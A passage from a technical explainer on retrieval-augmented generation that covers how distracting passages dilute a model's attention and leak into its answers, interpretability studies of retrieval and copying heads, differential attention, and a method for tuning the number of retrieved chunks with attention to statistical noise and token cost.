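| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

Abstention was the most common response here, but three of the five models answered wrongly more than a third of the time. The question set is so small that each question changes a model's rate by about 2 percentage points. On larger sets, Joren and colleagues found that models with insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-step questions. Even with sufficient context, the models in the table answered 3% to 25% of the human-labelled questions wrongly.

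Retrieval can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise abstain. With retrieved documents, Mistral 7B's abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, while its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. But on HotpotQA, its abstentions rose slightly. These results compare no documents with some documents, so they don't show whether abstention keeps falling as k grows from, say, 5 to 20.

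Forcing a model to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would also remove many correct answers. On the larger sets, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, some came from parametric knowledge, and others combined parametric knowledge with partial information from the documents. For a question about who voiced the character in the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*, the documents named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but did not connect the game to that character.

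## What happens inside the model when passages compete?

Extra passages can take attention away from the right passage, and their content can leak into the answer even when the model attends mostly to the right one. Experiments that edit a model's internal workings support both explanations. Loss of attention seems to matter most in prompts with hundreds or thousands of documents, while leaking content also affects very short prompts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small, because outside researchers can't inspect the internals of commercial ones.

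### The dilution argument

For each token in a prompt, a language model keeps a vector called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head scores every earlier token for how well it matches the current one. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which the head uses to average information from the earlier tokens. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

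To see what this means for k, treat each passage as a single item with one score. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the k − 1 rival passages all score s and the gold passage scores s + d, the gold passage's share of attention is

$$\frac{e^{s+d}}{e^{s+d} + (k-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^d}{e^d + k - 1}$$

With d = 3, the gold passage gets as much weight as about 20 rivals combined. Its share of the total weight falls from 0.83 at k = 5 to 0.51 at k = 20 and 0.17 at k = 100, even though its score stays the same.

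Hard distractors make the loss worse. Suppose that at k = 20, five of the 19 rivals score 2 points above the other 14. Each of the five then weighs as much as e², or 7.4, ordinary rivals, and the gold passage's share falls from 0.51 to

$$\frac{20.1}{20.1 + 5 \times 7.4 + 14} \approx 0.28$$

Adding 32 ordinary passages would have had the same effect. Near-duplicates also add up, because ten copies of a competing passage together weigh as much as one competing passage that scores 2.3 points higher. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of distractors that come in such clusters.

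This toy model leaves out a lot. A real model has many heads in many layers, so one head may attend strongly to the gold passage when another doesn't. Training can also increase the score gap d, and d would need to rise only from 3 to 6.2 to keep the gold passage's share at 0.83 as k grows from 5 to 100. Attention alone doesn't determine the answer, because later layers still have to use the information it collects.

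### Measurements in very long prompts

Gao and colleagues also measured the score gaps inside Llama 3.1 8B in their tests of long prompts, using the 1% to 2% of attention heads that scored the gold passage highest. The gold passage's average score was about 7 to 10 points above that of a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points above that of hard distractors. A token in a hard distractor therefore received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token.

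If the gold passage in the toy model scores 8.3 points above filler and 2.5 points above hard distractors, its share of the attention depends heavily on the mix. With 1,000 distractors of equal length, it gets 80% when all of them are filler, 11% when a tenth are hard, and 1% when all are hard. This matches the steep early drop in accuracy in those tests, but repeated filler draws unusually little attention. With ordinary irrelevant text, the first hard distractors would make less difference.

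In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied dilution in contexts of up to a million tokens. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read a collection of documents and identify the one that answers a query. The table shows results on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. The middle column gives the gold document's share of the attention output in layer 19, where the model selects an answer.

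| Documents in the prompt | Gold document's share of the attention output | Right document named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The number of competing documents alone can't explain such a steep fall. In the toy model, a share of 0.91 with 500 documents would drop only to about 0.34 with 10,000. One likely reason is that the larger collections also contained more hard distractors. Each query had 24, and the 10,000 documents included all of them, while the 500 included almost none. The gold document's score also fell as the collection grew far beyond the 256 documents used in training.

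Gollapudi and colleagues then limited the model's attention to the 256 highest-scoring documents from its middle layers onward. With 10,000 documents, the model named the right one for 18.8% of queries, up from 0.2%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. A conventional embedding retriever built from the same base model reached 20.2% and 79.5%, so the change recovered most of what seemed achievable. Another version, trained to multiply its attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, recovered nearly as much on MS MARCO. The same remedy follows from the toy model, where d has to grow with the logarithm of k to keep the share constant.

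These edits are good evidence that dilution caused most of the collapse. But the gold document still supplied 91% of the attention output with 500 documents in the prompt, so dilution may hardly matter at k = 20 for a model trained on such prompts.

Sharpening attention without retraining is less promising. Gao and colleagues divided Llama 3.1 8B's attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them. Accuracy fell regardless of the share of hard distractors, perhaps because the rest of the model had learned to work with the original scores.

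### How passages change the hidden states

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) examined the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses to begin its answer. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 (17 billion active parameters) and Qwen3-Next-80B on four question sets. They classed a question as easy if the model could answer it without passages and as hard otherwise.

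In the first setting, the prompt contained one passage. A random passage moved the hidden state far from where it was with no passage, while relevant and distracting passages moved it much less. The table shows Gemma's results on easy TriviaQA questions. The last column is for its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Passage | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Base version correct (%) |
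|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 92.4 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 79.5 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 89.4 |

The large shift in the hidden state occurred when the model declined to answer, and passages that led to wrong answers shifted it less. With a random passage, the instruction-trained model almost always declined to answer, even though it could answer all of these questions without one. The base model mostly ignored the random passage and its hidden states barely shifted, so instruction training probably causes much of the effect.

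In Llama 4, prompts with random passages formed a separate group by layer 23, while prompts with relevant and distracting passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped in the last layer. The model seems to detect a change of topic early but never fully separates evidence from passages that resemble it, which may be why distractors are harder to reject than random passages.

In the second setting, the prompt contained four passages, one relevant and three either distracting or random. The hidden states stayed close to those with the relevant passage alone. Yeh and Li conclude that one relevant passage anchors the model and largely preserves accuracy, but their accuracy figures are less reassuring. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the relevant passage alone, across the three models and four question sets.

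| Prompt | Easy questions (points) | Hard questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage and three distracting ones | −5.5 | −13.7 |
| Relevant passage and three random ones | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| All 20 retrieved passages | 0.0 | −9.0 |

Distracting passages lowered accuracy in all 24 comparisons, and they lowered it most where the model most needed the evidence. The loss was smaller with 20 passages than with four, possibly because a set of 20 can include several relevant ones.

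The plots of hidden states don't show this damage. They compress thousands of dimensions into two, so a difference large enough to change an answer may not be visible. The study also observes hidden states without editing them, so it can't establish that a shift in them causes a model to abstain.

### Heads that copy from the prompt

Some attention heads specialise in copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to repeat what it said. For each head, they counted how often it attended most strongly to the token in the text that the model was writing. Only 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the tokens, and the researchers called these retrieval heads.

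Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score below 50 on the hidden-sentence test, while switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. On questions about news articles, switching off retrieval heads lowered Mistral 7B's F1 score by up to 23.1%. The heads are therefore necessary for finding facts in a prompt. When an unedited model extracted the wrong text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. An error caused by a distractor might look like this, but this last finding is only a correlation.

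This way of finding heads can miss those that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

When a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, different attention heads seem to carry the two answers. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) calls them memory heads and context heads, and locates the conflict at the point where the model combines their outputs. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes how researchers have switched off selected heads to make a model rely more on one source or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so editing a single head may not work reliably.

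A model can also copy words from its prompt when no passages conflict. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that any word in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, an effect they call contextual entrainment. When the prompt included "Japan is in Asia", Llama 3.1 8B gave "Asia" a higher probability as the continent Greece is in. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely when it appeared in the prompt.

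The distracting words usually started with probabilities of 0.00001 to 0.001, which rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Even the largest of these increases leaves a word with a probability of about 0.1, so entrainment alone will rarely change a confident answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. If the same happens in RAG, every extra chunk slightly raises the probability of the names and dates it contains.

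When Niu and colleagues switched off 3% to 10% of the attention heads, the model's output became similar to its output without the distracting text. They found largely different heads for different kinds of fact. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 kinds of fact and found a shared set of heads. Distractors had lowered the right answer's lead over the distracting one by an average of 3.86 points on the model's internal scale. Switching off 80 shared heads raised the lead by about 1.5 times the amount lost.

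These results may not carry over to RAG. The prompts in Zheng and Shi's main test contained no evidence for the right answer, so the model had to rely on what it learned in training. In a RAG prompt, the same heads might also copy the correct answer from the gold passage. Zheng and Shi report that the model could still use context in simple ways after the edit, but their main experiments used only Llama 3.1 8B. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Niu and colleagues also used only that model in their search for heads.

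### Wrong answers despite well-placed attention

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested whether imprecise attention or leaking content causes errors. In a task much simpler than RAG, fifteen models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters read sequences of 24 letters and judged whether each letter matched the one N places earlier.

When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads had attended elsewhere in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on N. When it wrongly reported a match, the heads had usually attended to a misleading letter one place too early or too late. But the model's hidden states still recorded that the letter was in the wrong place. With N = 2, a simple classifier correctly identified 95% of these misleading letters from those states.

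Gong then edited the models and measured how well they told matches from non-matches, on a scale where 0 is chance. The median score at N = 4 was 0.91 before any edit. Sharpening attention in the top three heads raised the score by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified the irrelevant letters raised it by 0.60, with gains in 42 of 43 tests. This method requires knowing which item is the right one, so it can help diagnose the problem but not fix it. The result is still strong evidence that irrelevant content can corrupt an answer even in a very short prompt, where dilution is slight.

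Editing a model's attention has also improved accuracy on actual passages. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how information flowed through Llama 3 8B as it answered multi-step questions. Information passed through longer chains of steps and came from more parts of the prompt when the model answered correctly. Before wrong answers, the early layers linked the question to text from the passages before processing the question itself. Harder questions might produce both the different flow and the wrong answers, so these patterns alone don't show that the flow causes the errors.

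Guo and colleagues therefore multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages in the early layers. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. On 667 questions with both supporting and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or 34 more correct answers. This result supports their explanation, but it comes from one small model with all three changes applied together, so it is unclear which changes helped.

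### An architecture that subtracts attention noise

*Differential Transformer* (2024) builds a remedy into the model itself. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}(A_1) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}(A_2)\right)V$$

Differential attention computes (A₁ − λA₂)V, where A₁ and A₂ are two sets of attention weights, V holds the information to be averaged, and λ is a number the model learns. Suppose the first set gives the gold passage a weight of 0.28 and a distractor 0.10, while the second gives them 0.02 and 0.12. With λ = 0.8, the gold passage keeps a weight of about 0.26 and the distractor keeps almost none. "Differential Transformer" compares this subtraction to noise-cancelling headphones. It works only if the model learns to make the second set match the noise without also matching the evidence.

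The researchers trained models of about 3 billion parameters with and without this change. In one test, a text of 4,000 tokens assigned "magic numbers" to six cities, and the model had to give the numbers for two of them. The differential model was right 85% of the time and the ordinary one 55%. When the answer was at the end of the text, the differential model gave it 40% of its attention and the ordinary model gave it 9%. The change looks promising for helping models ignore similar-looking facts, but this test is much simpler than answering questions from retrieved passages.

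Adding differential attention to existing models has proved harder. *DiffLoRA* (2025) tried it with light fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, but ordinary fine-tuning did better on most tasks. The differential version did worse on RAG, possibly because the change damaged the model's ability to write fluent text. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) found that the original design also needs considerably more computation and memory in practice. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) instead fine-tunes existing models with an extra non-linear step in attention to help them filter out distracting documents.

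*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a normalisation step in the first design could magnify a head's output about 100 times and make large training runs unstable. The new version removes that step and generates text about as fast as an ordinary transformer. In unfinished training runs on trillions of tokens, it predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer. The team had not yet tested whether it reduces the loss of accuracy in long prompts.

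## How should a fixed k be chosen?

The best fixed k is usually the smallest one that gets close to the highest accuracy on questions like those the system will receive. Finding it requires testing different values of k with the same reader, reranker and chunk length as the finished system. Published defaults are useful starting points, but they come from other models and documents. Any fixed k is a compromise because it gives easy and hard questions the same number of chunks. Some systems choose k for each question instead.

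### When extra chunks pay

Let R(k) be recall, a(k) the reader's accuracy when the evidence is in the prompt, and b(k) its accuracy when the evidence is missing. (Earlier formulas called this last quantity c and held it constant.) Then

$$\text{Acc}(k) = R(k)\,a(k) + (1 - R(k))\,b(k)$$

Suppose a larger k changes these values to R′, a′ and b′. The change in accuracy has the same two terms as before, plus a third for the losses in b:

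$$\Delta\text{Acc} = (R' - R)(a' - b') \;-\; R\,(a - a') \;-\; (1 - R)(b - b')$$

The extra chunks raise accuracy only if the gain in recall, multiplied by a′ − b′, exceeds the losses in a and b, each weighted by the share of questions it affects.

The table below applies the formula to two readers that use the same retriever. All the numbers are invented.

| k | R | Fragile reader: a | Fragile reader: b | Fragile reader: accuracy | Sturdy reader: a | Sturdy reader: b | Sturdy reader: accuracy |
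|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.900 | 0.15 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.667 | 0.895 | 0.15 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.704 | 0.890 | 0.15 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.12 | **0.715** | 0.885 | 0.15 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.696 | 0.880 | 0.15 | 0.800 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.632 | 0.870 | 0.15 | **0.812** |

The fragile reader is most accurate at k = 10. Going from 10 chunks to 20 gains 0.04 × (0.77 − 0.10), or 2.7 points, on questions whose evidence is newly retrieved. It loses 0.85 × 0.05, or about 4.3 points, on questions whose evidence was already there, and another 0.3 points on questions whose evidence is still missing. Overall accuracy would have stayed level if a had fallen from 0.82 to about 0.79 instead of 0.77. The sturdy reader loses only 0.4 points in the same step, so its accuracy keeps rising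 up to 50 chunks.

A reader that often fails even with the right evidence gains less from higher recall. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), which covers documents that mix text and tables, returning 20 reranked results instead of 10 raised recall from 0.826 to 0.878. But GPT-4.1-mini answered only 35% of the questions correctly with perfect retrieval. The extra recall could therefore add at most 1.8 points of accuracy (0.052 × 0.35), and the gain would be canceled if the model's accuracy when the right evidence is retrieved fell by just over 2 points.

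### A tuning procedure

The terms of the equation can be measured directly:

1. Collect questions that resemble real use, with accepted answers and the passages that support them. Set some aside for a final check.
2. Fix the reader, prompt, reranker and chunk length. Retrieve the largest k once and cut the list for the smaller values, as *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) does with its top ten chunks.
3. Run the reader at widely spaced values, such as 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The run with no chunks shows what the reader knows already.
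4. For each question and each k, record whether all the necessary evidence reached the prompt and whether the answer was right, wrong or an abstention. Record the prompt length and response time too.
5. Compare the settings question by question, choose a k, and test it on the questions set aside.

Recording recall and accuracy separately shows where a failure began. In Muthyam's tests, for example, cutting documents into 80-token chunks and discarding the shortest pieces removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions from the collection before retrieval started, so no value of k could recover them. With 140-token chunks, only three questions lost their answers.

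a(k) can fall even when the extra chunks do no harm. Suppose 390 of 500 questions have their evidence in the prompt at k = 5, and the reader answers 86% of them correctly. At k = 10, the retriever finds evidence for 35 more questions, which happen to be hard, and the reader answers half of those correctly. If the first 390 answers stay the same, a(k) still falls from 0.86 to 0.83.

The remedy is to track the same questions from one k to the next and group them by whether their evidence is retrieved at both values, only at the larger one, or at neither. For the fragile reader, going from 10 chunks to 20 on 500 questions would put 425, 20 and 55 questions in these groups, respectively. If accuracy is uniform within each group, the reader gains about 13 correct answers where the evidence is newly found and loses about 22 elsewhere. Those losses are real harm, and reducing them requires a better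 reranker, a better reader or a smaller k.

Developers also need to choose a scoring rule before the sweep begins. Plain accuracy treats an abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad, which suits a trivia game better than a medical service. Where wrong answers are harmful, the score can subtract points for each one, which may change the best k.

### How many questions the comparison needs

The difference between the fragile reader's accuracy at 10 and 20 chunks is 1.9 points, which a test with 500 questions would probably miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for two settings that answer the same n questions. If dᵢ is the score on question i at one setting minus its score at the other, and d̄ is the average difference, then

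$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

When answers are scored as right or wrong, each dᵢ is 1, 0 or −1. If a share p of the answers changes between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p/n). The table shows this margin in percentage points.

| Questions | 5% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
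| 50 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Using the same questions for both settings roughly halves the margin of error. If each setting had its own 500 questions and accuracy was about 70%, the margin would be 5.7 points instead of 2.8, because one set might be easier than the other.

A margin equal to the true difference is still not enough, because the measured difference will fall short of it about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula also requires the test to detect a real difference in, say, 80% of cases. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. If 10% of answers change, detecting the fragile reader's 1.9-point loss would take about 2,200.

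A small pilot can also give an inaccurate estimate of the retriever's performance. Banerjee and colleagues found that the top ten chunks contained all the facts needed for 28% of the 50 questions in their pilot, but for only 19% of all 2,255 usable questions. An error of that size is not unusual with 50 questions, and it would make k = 10 look considerably better than it is.

These formulas treat questions as independent. But a model tends to get questions about the same document right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If a company writes ten questions about each of fifty manuals, its test may be closer in precision to one with 50 independent questions than one with 500.

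Answers can also change between two runs of the same setting. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. On 164 programming problems, comparing typical models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

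A simple check when choosing k is to run the same setting twice. If 8% of answers change between two runs at k = 10, and 10% change between k = 10 and k = 20, the extra chunks did not cause most of the changes between k = 10 and k = 20. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, would make the runs agree more. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior being tested.

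*evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that computes such intervals from a table of per-question scores. It warns that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise, even with a few thousand questions. That is true when the scores come from separate question sets, but the margin is smaller when neighboring values of k are tested on the same questions, because their answers are often the same. With 3,000 shared questions and 10% of answers changing, the margin is 1.1 points.

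Testing many settings also makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. The final check on unused questions protects against the same error.

Often the data will not identify a single best k. In the agent-memory tests, for example, k = 5 did about as well as the default of 15 with a third of the text, but the interval included losses of up to 2.8 points. Someone willing to accept a loss of that size might choose 5 rather than stay at 15 or collect more questions.

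### Chunk length and token budgets

Ten 100-token chunks and ten 1,000-token chunks have the same k, but the second set is ten times as long. Researchers comparing chunk lengths therefore often fix a token budget instead of k and add chunks in rank order until they reach it. *HiChunk* (2025) recommends comparing chunking methods at equal token budgets, because a larger budget usually improved answers with any of the methods.

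*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) tested context budgets from 500 to 10,000 tokens and chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. Ministral-8B, a small model from 2024, answered questions from Natural Questions. With 300-token chunks that kept sentences whole, similarity to the reference answer held steady up to 2,500 tokens and was 4% to 5% lower at 10,000. Exact match was highest at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly eight of those chunks.

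Abstentions fell from about 30% of questions at 500 tokens of context to 11% at 10,000, but rose with longer chunks. Bennani and Moslonka suggest that fewer long chunks fit in the prompt, so it is more likely to miss a narrow fact. They recommend 500 tokens of context for summaries and explanations, because the similarity score tended to be highest there. This advice is less well supported, because their tests used short factual questions and the reader model abstained on nearly a third of them at that length.

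*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) found that a far larger token budget worked best. In one test, GPT-4o answered 229 multiple-choice questions about documents averaging 184,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose until the prompt held 30,000 tokens, or about 300 chunks of up to 100 tokens, and then levelled off and declined.

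At that budget, GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the chunks in their original document order and 87.8% with the most similar chunks first. Passages from one long story make more sense in order, and this matters more as k grows. The result may not apply to a collection of unrelated documents. The best budget was 2,500 tokens in one study and 30,000 in another, which is a good reason not to copy either number.

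In the agent-memory tests, chunk length hardly affected the overall score. With k fixed at 15, chunks of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens scored between 48.0% and 48.4% overall, although the longest chunks supplied eight times as much text as the shortest. But the shortest chunks scored highest on finding specific facts (70.5%, compared with 66.3% for the longest) and lowest on questions about long stretches of text.

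For questions that need several documents, the number of distinct documents in the prompt matters as well as the number of chunks. The same k covers fewer documents when they are long. In *Cartridges at Scale*, ten chunks came from eight or nine documents in collections of short documents, but from only four or five in collections of long ones.

### The reranker and the reader

A reranker lets a system reach the same recall with a smaller k, so a k chosen without a reranker will often be too large after one is added. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) found that reranking helped most when the system kept few passages. With passages of up to 2,000 tokens and k = 3, reranking raised the share of fully relevant passages from 39.7% to 44.8%. In the agent-memory tests, removing the reranker at k = 15 lowered the overall score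 by 3.9 points, more than any change of k between 5 and 60 did.

The reader determines how fast a and b fall as the prompt grows. In *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of three readers, three embedding models, three chunk lengths, two amounts of overlap and three values of k, for a total of 162 configurations on each of five question sets. On four of the five sets, the effect of k differed between readers by more than chance would explain, even though all three were open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

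The best k also depended on how answers were scored. The table shows two scores for each k, averaged over all configurations with that k. One is a language model's judgment of the answers, and the other is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response.

| Question set | Judge: k = 3 | Judge: k = 5 | Judge: k = 10 | Word recall: k = 3 | Word recall: k = 5 | Word recall: k = 10 |
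|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Biomedical reports | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia, long answers | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Wikipedia, short answers | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| IBM product manuals | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On the product manuals, the judge's scores were highest with 3 chunks, while word recall was highest with 10. Word recall does not penalize extra material, so it may give higher scores to the longer answers that some readers write when they have more text. The 3-point advantage for 3 chunks in the judge's scores is also uncertain, because the manuals set had only 45 questions for tuning. The choice of reader mattered much more on that set, where the best and worst averages differed by 11 points.

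Testing every combination takes a lot of computation and is rarely necessary. Orbach and colleagues found that testing about ten of 162 configurations was enough to match the full search. Choosing the reader and embedding model first, then the chunk length and overlap, and finally k worked better than following the order of the pipeline. Trying random configurations also worked well. In *Beyond Grid Search*, Afzal, Zheng and Matthes cut tuning time by up to 84% with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

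Orbach and colleagues also saved money by tuning on a tenth of the questions and a smaller document collection, with about 1,000 passages instead of 178,890 for one Wikipedia set. Shrinking the collection can make the chosen k too small, because recall levels off at a smaller k when there are fewer passages to search. Sampling questions but keeping the whole collection avoids this bias, although it doesn't reduce the cost of indexing.

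A new sweep of k is needed whenever the reader model changes. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, GPT-5.4 scored 6 to 7 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini on the same retrieved documents. If GPT-5.4 also tolerates irrelevant text better, a k chosen for GPT-4.1-mini will be too small for it.

### What extra tokens cost

Each added chunk lengthens the prompt, and providers usually charge by the token. For the sturdy reader in the invented example, going from 10 chunks to 20 raises accuracy by 2.5 points. With 300-token chunks, that is about 120,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Going from 20 to 50 adds only 1.3 points, or about 700,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Many users would stop at 20, even though accuracy is still rising at k = 50.

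Longer prompts also take longer to process. In Muthyam's tests on a single older graphics card, raising k from 2 to 5 increased the average response time from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of repeated text, can greatly reduce cost and delay. It helps less with retrieved chunks because they change with every question.

When a model can search repeatedly, a very small k can use more tokens and time than a larger one. In *VikingRAG* (2026), where the model decides whether to search again after reading each batch of results, k = 1 used more of both than k = 10 because the model made more searches. It was also less accurate. With k = 100, token use and delay rose sharply. For such a system, the total tokens and time per question are a better guide to choosing k than the length of one prompt.

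### Published defaults

The best-known recommendation comes from Anthropic's September 2024 post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*. Anthropic tried passing 5, 10 and 20 chunks to the model and reported that 20 worked best. The post's method adds a short explanation to each chunk before indexing, for example which company and quarter a revenue figure belongs to. The version with a reranker retrieves 150 candidates and keeps the best 20.

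However, the published results measure retrieval rather than answer accuracy. Anthropic's main score was the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20, and *Contextual Retrieval Appendix II* gives the same measure for the top 10 and top 5, along with a score for ranking quality. The share of missing documents can't rise as k grows, so 20 was bound to do at least as well as 5 or 10. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra chunks distracted the language model. In the post, Anthropic warns that more text can distract models and advises developers to experiment with their own use case.

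The post also suggests skipping retrieval and putting the whole collection in the prompt if it is under 200,000 tokens. That was bold advice for 2024, when several leading models lost accuracy well before 125,000 tokens in the Databricks tests. It is more plausible for the strongest models of 2026, but it still needs testing, like any other value of k. The evidence for using the full text is better when the text is much shorter. Laitenberger and colleagues found that GPT-4o did best with the full document, at 91.2%, on documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens.

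Other defaults supply much less text. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) describes ten chunks of 512 characters, with 100 characters of overlap, as common community settings. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 1,300 tokens, about half the length of five Databricks chunks. The paper kept these settings to avoid favoring its own method, and found that larger chunks scored higher in one check. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) advises small firms to start with 2,000 to 3,000 tokens and raise the limit if their model can handle more.

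A budget of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens is a sensible starting point for short factual questions and a small reader, and is consistent with Bennani and Moslonka's result. For a strong current model, or for questions that draw on many documents, the sweep should extend to tens of thousands of tokens before anyone concludes that more text doesn't help.

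## Can k be chosen separately for each question?

A system can choose k separately for each question, which usually reduces the amount of text the reader receives. It is harder to show that this gives better answers than a well-tuned fixed k. The best evidence that it does comes from models that read the candidate passages and pick a set of them. Rules based on similarity scores mostly save tokens.

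*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a question that most models can answer without any passage, what Paris is the capital of, with one that asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region that contains Philipsburg. Answering the second question takes four reasoning steps, because the system has to identify the people and the region before it can look for the date.

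Suppose the evidence for a single-fact question ranks first, while a four-step question needs the passages at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 15. With k = 5, the first question gets four useless passages and the second gets only two of the four it needs. With k = 15, the second question gets all four, but the first gets 14 useless passages.

The invented fragile and sturdy readers used earlier to compare fixed values of k give a rough idea of the possible gain. A perfect selector would give each question the smallest k that reaches its evidence, or one chunk if the evidence is out of reach. With this selector, the fragile reader's accuracy would rise from 71.5% at its best fixed k to about 82%. The sturdy reader's accuracy would rise only from 81.2% to 83.5%, but it would read fewer than five chunks per question on average instead of 50. Real selectors have to estimate where the evidence is, so they will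 gain less.

### Cutting the list by score

The simplest rule keeps every passage whose similarity to the question is above a fixed threshold. But a score of 0.55 may be high for one question and low for another. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on the NeuCLIR collection in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*. A threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between questions. Raising it to 0.60 lowered the average to 43%.

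*Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) presents Adaptive-k, which chooses k using the gaps between scores instead of their absolute size. It sorts the passages by similarity and keeps those before the largest drop between consecutive scores. If the scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58, the largest drop is 0.18, after the third passage, so k = 3.

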